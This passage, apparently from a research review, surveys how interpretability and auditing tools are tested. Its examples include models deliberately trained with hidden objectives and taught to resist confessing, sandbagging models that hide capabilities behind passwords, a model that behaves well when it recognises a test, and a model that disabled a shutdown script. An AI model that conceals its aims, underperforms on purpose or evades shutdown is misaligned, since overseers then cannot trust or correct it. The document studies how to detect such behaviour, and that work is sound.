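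Three of the four teams found the objective. They could use several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits their success to inspecting which features were active. Some black-box techniques also worked occasionally. When auditors had the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when it continued a text that described the assistant in the third person. The model had learned not to reveal the biases when speaking as the assistant, and these techniques take it out of that role.

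The game is good evidence that people can sometimes uncover an aim that a model conceals, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability. The sparse autoencoder's makers had trained it on the same synthetic documents that gave the model its objective, an advantage that an outside auditor would often lack. Players also can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so nobody can change one tool and see whether the result changes.

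### An open copy of the model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released their replication in December 2025 so that others could test methods on it. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and the original documents, but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler procedure, direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each prompt, they sampled six answers, counted the biases each exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two answers with the most to the two with the fewest. They then used another round of DPO to train it to resist attempts to extract a confession.

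After DPO, the model exploited five held-out biases much more often. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained it to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the biases covered in that training more often, but exploited the held-out ones less often than it had after training on the documents alone. They suspect that flaws in the filtering of the training data trained it not to exploit the held-out biases. The check with newly invented preferences showed only a small effect, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped, so the copy's aim may be less general than the original's.

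The copy reveals its hidden behaviour less readily than the original. After the last stage of training, an automated interrogator almost never got the copy to disclose this behaviour, even when the interrogator knew the biases or could write the opening words of the copy's reply. The two black-box techniques that had sometimes worked on the original also failed on the copy.

A sparse autoencoder provided more evidence, even though it was not trained on the synthetic documents. The researchers looked at the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn and found one that also fired wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance when it recommended a film or wrote a number with needless decimal places. It also fired on the documents about biases. This suggests that the model connects its different behaviours with what it learned about reward models.

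However, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama. The researchers knew the biases when they picked it out, and they acknowledge that it might not have helped a blinded team. The evidence is also only correlational, and the answer key can't show whether the model uses the feature.

Later methods have recovered some of the biases. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's output probabilities with those of the model it was trained from. The tokens it reports include "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which each match a planted bias, and "AI", which matches the biases' common theme. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of other models with planted behaviours. Adding these weights to a model makes it describe what it has learned. With this adapter, the copy reported 16 of the 52 biases,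 compared with 2 without it. It never reported trying to please a reward model, which would have explained the biases to an auditor.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one secret gives little evidence about which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours from Llama 3.3 70B and replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation as often as needed. Each model plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others depend on the context, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, or inventing citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

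The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations that had found the behaviour in PRISM-4, so it learned how it was supposed to behave from descriptions of itself.

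Many of the models then admitted their behaviour when asked. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time and those trained on transcripts 9%. To suppress these confessions, the researchers collected examples with an automated interrogator and rewrote them to remove the admissions. One version of each model learned to imitate the rewritten answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Another was trained with a method called KTO, which used the rewritten answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones. KTO worked better, reducing the confession rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions give 56 models.

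The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and the investigation succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

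Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples from the model. Prefilling forces the reply to begin with words the agent chooses. User sampling has the model write the user's message. Text completion has the model continue raw text without the chat format. Each also comes in a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results at once. The last black-box tool provides transcripts from Petri, an automated tester that runs models through a standard set of scenarios.

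The white-box tools are sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations to push the model towards, for example, honesty or confession. The logit lens shows which tokens already score highest at a middle layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

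| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped only on the easiest models. The next table compares the average success rate of the five white-box configurations with that of chat alone.

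| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points better |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | SFT | Within a point |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, models trained on documents with SFT against confession, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, models trained on transcripts with KTO. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues later found large differences between training methods even among models that showed a behaviour equally often. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) add in *How to train your model organism* that training a behaviour into a model often damages its other abilities, which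 can also affect how well tools recover the behaviour.

### Why generated prompts did best

Scaffolded text completion raised the agent's success rate by more than 20 points, while plain text completion did not raise it, although both give the agent the same kind of access to the model. The benefit therefore came from the quantity and variety of the prompts. Without the scaffold, the agent did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the investigations where it was available. When the agent had prefilling, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

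The best tools also take the model out of the assistant's role, in which it was trained not to confess. For example, the model that favours Anthropic researchers behaves normally with everyone else, so an agent that only chats with it gets no evidence of this. When the agent had the model write user messages, many of them introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher. The agent then claimed to work for different employers and found that the model treated it differently. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 of the version trained on transcripts, both of which had also had SFT against confession.

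These tools help most on models trained on documents, where scaffolded text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time. This is to be expected, since a model that has read 40,000 documents about its own behaviour is likely to reproduce something similar when it continues raw text. But a model that learned a bad behaviour from flawed rewards would have no such documents to reproduce. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. The headline success rates probably reflect how these models learned their secrets more than how well generated prompts would work on a model whose hidden behaviour nobody had planted.

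Some tools gave the agent good evidence, but it didn't use that evidence to reach a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured it by running each tool on each model without the agent and having another language model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour.

The gap arose partly because agents didn't use their tools enough and partly because some tools distracted them. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those agents spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated these false reports.

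The agents also struggled to get from a clue to the right hypothesis. One model's planted behaviour is to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. These features are a strong hint to someone who already knows the answer, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

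Sparse autoencoders did better on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It found the behaviour 14 times with activation oracles, and 15 times each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

These results come from one fairly small model using each tool. A more capable investigator might use an autoencoder's output much better, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. A new tool has also changed the ranking. Shenoy and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the agent succeeded 59% of the time with their introspection adapter, against 53% for the next-best tool. The corrected AuditBench results put scaffolded text completion at 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than reported.

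The correction followed a mistake in the planted models. About 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, and some models learned to invent user messages. Sheshadri and colleagues found the fault by searching more than 11,000 transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted, then retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. An auditor who correctly reported the invented messages would have been marked wrong because that behaviour wasn't in the answer key.

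### Separating a tool's contribution from prompting

If an auditor finds a behaviour with a white-box tool, prompting might have found it too. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate what the tool contributes from what prompting can find. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a randomly generated decision tree that used between one and four of the ten. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other pieces of information, and the rest learned no explanation.

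An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions. Let D be the decisions it saw, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that, for the best possible predictor, the tool can improve accuracy by at most

√( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If the model explains itself fully and truthfully, there is nothing left for the tool to add.

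In the experiments, when the model's explanations were truthful, asking for one worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When explanations were false or missing, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each piece of information affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve accuracy. Further analysis suggested that their output mostly reflected which pieces of information were present and their values, and was little help in identifying which ones the model used.

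Pando comes closer to a known mechanism than AuditBench does, because the experimenters know exactly which inputs should affect each decision. They still don't know how the network stores the rule, and Zhong and colleagues say they don't expect to find a decision tree inside it. The test can therefore show that a method picked the wrong inputs, but not that it described the wrong circuit.

### Sandbagging and false alarms

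Every model in AuditBench has a planted hidden behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. The benchmark therefore measures how often an auditor misses a planted behaviour, but not how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested for both errors. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

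A red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to say which ones and on which tests. To prove that a sandbagging model hadn't lost the ability, the red team built in a password that restored its full performance. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits to confuse the blue team. For comparison, the blue team had Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model they knew was honest.

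The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The last two columns of the table give their overall confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging? | Phase one | Phase two |
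|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate Llama 3.1 8B on most tests | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to do badly on hacking exercises only, and to overuse double negatives | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Trained it to overuse double negatives and repeat the answer options | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Trained it to switch languages now and then | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Took a copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

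The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, they flagged all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, which sandbagged on most of the tests, was fit to deploy. They were 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, though it was their own honest reference model with padding added. They had expected a larger model to do better and took its ordinary mistakes as signs of deceit. Taylor and colleagues note that the rules may have encouraged exaggerated confidence, since the team could win only by giving each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging.

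Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained Cedar to match Llama 3.1 8B's next-token probabilities, so it made the mistakes a weaker model would make and they didn't look deliberate. The automated analysis also produced many false suspicions about harmless models. One report cited Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as a sign that it was aiming for an unremarkable result.

Prompting was no more reliable. The blue team expected a sandbagger to improve more than an honest model under certain instructions, including some that shouldn't help, such as Bible verses. But several harmless models improved as much as Cedar or more. In an earlier practice game, where the sandbaggers were cruder and the harmless models had no distracting habits, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

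The white-box method in the first phase was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. The blue team trained it to distinguish a model told to be honest from one told to be dishonest. Its scores on Cedar were clearly high across many tests, which made it arguably the best method of that phase. But double negatives also triggered it, as the red team had expected, so it gave false alarms on Baobab. The blue team couldn't tell whether the probe was detecting deception or something else and largely ignored it, even though its results on Cedar were correct.

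After the game, the passwords allowed a partial check of the probes. Cedar's probe scores fell when the password restored its performance, so they tracked something related to sandbagging. Oak's scores did not fall. This check is a little more informative than a list of behaviours because it compares the same network with and without the planted behaviour, but it doesn't identify the computation responsible.

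Training worked best. The blue team trained each model on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score jumped. Cedar improved sharply, and the team changed their minds about it. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, where it would have raised the score by about 35 points. But Baobab also gained 10 points on a science test, and the honest reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test, so a jump doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, since a developer who trains every model this way gets its full performance whether or not it was sandbagging.

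The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, and found features related to errors and hedging in both sandbaggers. The autoencoders might also have caused more false alarms. In the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything.

Shenoy and colleagues later tried their introspection adapter on Cedar and Oak. The two models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The adapter didn't identify what either model was doing. An auditor with a single suspicious answer would also have to allow for a high rate of false alarms.

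In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also use training to detect hidden behaviour. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small share of its weights change, usually 3 to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. Neither model learns anything if too few weights can change, and both learn the behaviour equally well if too many can.

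Researchers planted five behaviours that appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, and trained a matching control model for each. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the planted models from the controls. After training just 5% of the weights, all five planted models showed their behaviour more strongly than the controls. This method also separated seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, using training examples merely related to the planted behaviour. For the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing powerful models quickly.

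An auditor using this method doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but does need to suspect the behaviour already and have something to compare the model with. Kane and colleagues haven't yet tested the method against other tools in a blinded audit. The sandbagging games suggest that a promising method is most likely to have problems in such an audit, because the auditors there had to decide what counted as suspicious without knowing which models were harmless.

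## The case for testing on ordinary trained models

A tool that finds planted circuits or behaviours may still fail on a model that nobody designed as a test. Some researchers therefore test on ordinary trained models. They judge a method by how well it predicts the effects of new interventions, how it compares with simpler tools such as prompting, or whether it helps with a practical job such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Similarly, in systems biology, CausalBench scores network inference on data from real cells instead of simulated ones.

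### A benchmark without an answer key

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), sets up a standard comparison of this kind. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four main tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers, and school science questions. Researchers had already studied the first two tasks heavily, and Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because almost nobody had studied them.

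Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, such as the same question with its answers reordered. These supply the replacement values for interchange interventions. The pairing has to be fixed because it partly defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model chooses between the right name and a random name, rather than between the two people in the sentence.

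The benchmark has one track for circuits and another for individual variables. Most tasks also have a private test set. Entrants upload their circuits or features, and the organisers evaluate them on prompts the entrants have never seen. In the indirect object task, these prompts use new names and objects. A method therefore can't do well just by fitting the public prompts, although a circuit that works on new prompts could still be the wrong circuit.

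### The circuit track

The circuit track starts from faithfulness. Let m be the model's preference for the correct answer over the counterfactual one, measured as a difference in logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens). If N is the full network, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ the network with everything ablated, then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the full network scores the right answer 3 points above the wrong one, and the fully ablated network scores it 3 points below. A circuit that scores the right answer 1.5 points above the wrong one has a faithfulness of (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 0.75. If the circuit scores it 4.5 points above, its faithfulness is 1.25, because it leaves out components that narrow the gap in the full network.

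Whether 1.25 is better than 0.75 depends on the purpose. Someone looking for the parts that help the model succeed would say yes, but someone who wants to explain what the model does would consider the two circuits equally far off. Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier work had mixed up these aims, and they use a separate metric for each. If Cₖ is the circuit a method returns when it may keep a proportion k of the connections, the metrics are

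CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. In practice, they measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and estimate the areas. A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) is good, while the best possible CMD (circuit-model distance) is zero. Using many sizes means that a method's score doesn't depend on where its makers set the cutoff.

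EAP with integrated gradients did best on average. One version had a CMD between 0.00 and 0.22 across the models and tasks, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Methods that select whole components did much worse, because including a component brings in all its outgoing connections. Methods that used counterfactual values to find a circuit beat those that used averages, as expected, since the evaluation also uses counterfactual values. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the ablation method reversed the ranking of discovery methods.

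MIB also includes one model with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used the InterpBench procedure to train it to follow a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. The model has six layers with four heads each. Because they know which connections belong to the circuit, they can report an AUROC for this model, which they can't do for the other four.

The two kinds of score sometimes disagree sharply. The most direct method intervenes on every connection separately and measures the exact effect. Its CMD of 0.02 was the best for the indirect object task on GPT-2 small, but its AUROC on the model with the known circuit was 0.28, which is worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, or that the effects of removing connections one at a time don't predict the effect of removing many together. The result is puzzling because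 ACDC also intervenes on one connection at a time and did very well on other InterpBench models. One model isn't enough to settle this. They also don't report CMD for the known-circuit model, the only one where they could have checked whether a good CMD goes with finding the right connections.

In a public contest on the benchmark later that year, teams improved on the original scores by combining several methods and by discarding connections whose effect changed sign from one sample to another. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, found no overall winner because the best method depended on the metric.

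### Locating a variable inside a model

The second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. Researchers first write down a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model adds the units, determines whether to carry a one, and uses the carry when it adds the tens. The method then has to find features that function as the carry.

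Mueller and colleagues test the proposed features with interchange interventions. For example, the base might be 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the counterfactual 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the hypothesised algorithm computes 17 + 25 using the carry value from 30 + 47, it outputs 32 instead of 42. The network should also output 32 when the proposed features are set to their values from the counterfactual run. The score is the proportion of such pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree, so this part of MIB directly tests predictions about new interventions.

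Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, learns the features from the hypothesis. It doesn't assume that a variable occupies particular neurons. Instead, it looks for a small set of directions in the activation space, which can cut across many neurons. Let the columns of a matrix U be k directions of length one at right angles to each other, and let h_b and h_s be the activations at some point in the network on the base and the counterfactual. The intervention sets the activation to

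h = h_b + U Uᵀ (h_s − h_b)

The intervention replaces the part of the activation along the chosen directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts U until the network's outputs after the intervention match those of the hypothesised algorithm as closely as possible. The researchers then test the directions on new pairs.

The comparison methods were swapping the whole activation and training a mask to select the best subset of neurons or of sparse autoencoder features. A neuron here is any single dimension of an activation. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

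| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the answer, simple multiple choice | 78 | 57 | 56 | 49 |
| Continent of a named city | 69 | 64 | 64 | 52 |
| Carry in addition | 52 | 52 | 41 | 35 |

DAS did best overall, partly because it is the only method that can adjust its directions to fit the hypothesis. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than raw neurons. This is more damaging to the autoencoder than doing worse than DAS, because the mask helped the features and the neurons equally. If the autoencoder had separated the model's concepts properly, its features should have been easier to use than the neurons.

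No method convincingly found the carry variable, and on Gemma 2 2B all of them performed at chance. Mueller and colleagues say that these models may not have a carry variable at all, or may store it in a form that none of the methods can detect. Because the models' true mechanisms are unknown, the benchmark can't be used to tell whether a method missed a real variable or correctly found none.

High scores can also be misleading. In the 2025 contest, extensions of DAS with nonlinear functions raised the average score for a city's continent on Llama from 75% to as much as 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function may seem to find a variable that the model doesn't contain, because the function has learned to compute that variable itself, and they call for additional controls.

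### Published circuits as reference answers

Researchers often use the circuit found by hand for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small as a reference answer, but Gupta and colleagues had already cast doubt on it. The circuit has 26 attention heads, some of which copy a name into the answer, while others stop the copying heads from picking the repeated name.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether this circuit also accounts for the model's mistakes. The circuit's faithfulness, the usual measure, is excellent at 0.956. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, it made the same choice as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On the latter, the circuit usually gave the correct answer, so it is a better description of how to do the task than of what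 GPT-2 does.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted attention heads that would reproduce the errors, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did worse, as did biasing the answer towards the wrong name. In some cases, they could trace how an omitted head changed which name the copying heads retrieved.

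If scorers used the published circuit as the reference, a discovery method would lose marks for each of these heads it returned. Errors are rare in this task, but that doesn't fully explain why circuits fail to reproduce them. On one of MIB's science tasks, Gemma got 38% of the examples used for discovery wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its errors. Part of the gap on the science tasks comes from close calls, where small differences between the circuit and the model can change the answer. In the indirect object task, the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared only equally close cases.

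Published descriptions of what a circuit's components do can be as doubtful as the list of components. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs experiments on each component of a circuit and describes its role, then compared the agent's descriptions with those in six published analyses. The agent did fairly well, but some of the disagreements cast doubt on the published descriptions. For example, one head in Pythia-160M had been labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but on 150 ordinary texts that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

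Agreement was not always good evidence either, because the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses. A newly built model with a planted circuit avoids this problem, since nobody has written about it yet.

A reference circuit is also specific to one network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that other researchers trained from different random starting points. At the paper's threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient set of attention heads for indirect object identification has three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models.

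### The pragmatic position

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains that the team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete problems on today's models that stand in for a larger safety goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would change a researcher's mind about whether they were getting closer to that goal.

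One reason for the change was Nanda and colleagues' experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on the method and mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. They say this taught them little, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would make possible. They learned more from testing specific predictions. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. They still consider autoencoders useful for finding things researchers hadn't thought to look for.

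Their main example of success comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better for this than simple steering.

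Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with the method that takes the least effort, even if it doesn't involve the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, they read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. To test this explanation without white-box tools, they predicted that the model would comply if the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, and it always did.

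Some researchers are wary of toy models and models with planted behaviours, which they think are artificial enough that people may end up studying the models' quirks. They have the same concern about very small language models such as GPT-2 small, so they don't consider a model suitable just because it was trained in the ordinary way.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want researchers to say what decision a finding would change, make that change themselves, and show that it works better than prompting or fine-tuning. This standard is demanding because prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods on AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models that they cite. They also argue that practical tests make findings more credible, since a finding that only reflects a quirk of the analysis is less likely to be useful.

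### Whether a useful method is also right

Success on a task doesn't show that the explanation behind it is correct. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this for Sonnet 4.5. The direction Anthropic subtracted might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. They don't think this happened, but the 8% figure alone can't rule it out.

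Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this a general objection in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. For example, if steering along a direction makes a model refuse more requests, the researcher has found a way to control refusals, but the direction may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. They say researchers should state exactly which causal claim they are making and which alternatives their experiments leave open, so that developers can judge when the method is likely to stop working.

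In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding, which the DeepMind team gave up. He argues that a fix nobody understands may fail without warning on a new kind of model. He also argues that researchers seeking full understanding can get feedback by adopting stricter and stricter tests of faithfulness, and he says every current method scores zero on the strictest ones available. His own team has found circuits with only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, but in models that it trained from scratch to have few connections. He thinks the techniques could extend to existing models, but this has not yet been shown.

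A 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, makes a more practical complaint. It argues that work on a model's internals takes far more resources than black-box methods, and that if it has to compete with them on every task, researchers will drop projects that teach them something about the model but don't improve a metric.

The pragmatists have a reasonable answer to much of this. Nanda and colleagues allow proxy tasks that involve predicting the effect of an intervention as well as ones that involve improving a model's behaviour, so a researcher defending an explanation can pick an intervention for which rival explanations imply different effects. This is close to what Joshi and colleagues ask for. The DeepMind team also warns against optimising too hard for any one proxy. For example, a lie detector that only recognises explicit statements of an intention to lie would do well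 on a benchmark full of them but miss real strategic deception. They suggest repeatedly testing a method on different data and looking for ways it could do well on the proxy without achieving the goal. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both camps, proposes training AI assistants to predict the effects of large numbers of interventions and requiring them to explain what they learn in a form people can check.

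Many uses don't require a correct explanation. A developer who wants to reduce a known fault can measure whether it becomes less common, and has little need to know whether the direction they subtracted is a natural unit of the model's computation. This argument is weaker when the task is to find out something nobody can observe independently. For example, no one has separately measured how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it never suspected a test, so there is nothing to compare the 8% with.

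Testing a method on that kind of problem requires knowing the answer, usually because someone planted it. Nanda and colleagues themselves cite the 2025 auditing game as a good proxy task. They question how well it represents a real investigation, because the players received a dataset that included the suspicious documents used to give the model its hidden objective, and some winning solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

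## How systems biology tested network inference

In the 2000s, the number of methods for inferring gene networks was doubling about every two years, but biologists had little impartial evidence about which ones worked. Most comparisons covered only a few algorithms, and the people who ran them had often written one of the algorithms. *Revealing strengths and weaknesses of methods for gene network inference* (Marbach, Prill and colleagues, 2010) describes how the DREAM project (Dialogue on Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods) tried to fix this with open contests.

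### A blind contest

DREAM's organisers borrowed the format from CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. CASP uses proteins whose structure a laboratory has worked out but not yet published, so no contestant has seen the correct answer. The organisers couldn't do the same with gene networks, because contestants would recognise a well-studied network and no experiment could establish the full wiring of an unfamiliar one. They therefore simulated their own networks.

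Teams in the contest received measurements from a network without seeing its wiring, and the organisers scored the answers without knowing which methods had produced them. Blind testing of this kind is less common in interpretability. MIB, for example, keeps a private test set of prompts, but most of its models have no known mechanism to withhold from entrants.

After the second DREAM conference, some biologists argued that contestants should predict only measurable quantities, since a gene network is itself a model. Prill and colleagues saw merit in this argument, and the 2008 round, DREAM3, included contests in predicting measurements. In one of these, teams had to predict how proteins in liver cells would respond to new combinations of drugs and stimuli. Both winning teams used purely statistical methods without reference to a signalling network, so their success doesn't show whether anyone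 could recover the network. The organisers also kept the inference contest, because funding, conferences and publications showed that biologists still considered network inference worthwhile.

In another DREAM3 contest, the organisers made a mistake that blinding didn't prevent. Teams had to match four sets of measurements to molecules in a signalling pathway. The instructions implied that each set covered one form of a molecule, but two sets covered the active and inactive forms together. The organisers discovered this only after scoring, when participants questioned the laboratory that had supplied the data.

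### Simulating a gene network

The networks came from *GeneNetWeaver*, a program described by Schaffter, Marbach and Floreano (2011). Earlier programs often wired genes together at random, which misses features of real networks such as their tendency to form tightly connected groups. GeneNetWeaver instead extracts a group of connected genes from a published wiring diagram for the bacterium *E. coli* or for yeast. The published diagram is incomplete, but this doesn't matter because the extracted piece is the complete and correct wiring of the simulated network.

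The program then adds equations for how each gene behaves. A cell first copies an active gene into messenger RNA (transcription) and then uses the RNA to make protein (translation). If xᵢ is the amount of RNA from gene i and yᵢ the amount of its protein, then

dxᵢ/dt = mᵢ fᵢ(y) − λᵢ xᵢ

dyᵢ/dt = rᵢ xᵢ − μᵢ yᵢ

Here mᵢ is the gene's maximum transcription rate, rᵢ is its translation rate, and λᵢ and μᵢ are the rates at which the RNA and protein break down. The wiring enters through fᵢ, which gives the gene's activity, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), as a function of the proteins that control it. For a gene with one activating regulator, and no activity without it,

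f(y) = v / (1 + v), where v = (y/k)ⁿ

The constant k is the amount of regulator protein at which the gene is half active, and n sets how sharply the gene responds to changes in that amount. With k = 1 and n = 2, raising the amount from 1 to 2 increases the gene's activity from 50% to 80%. A gene with several regulators has a longer formula, which can require all of them to be present or only one.

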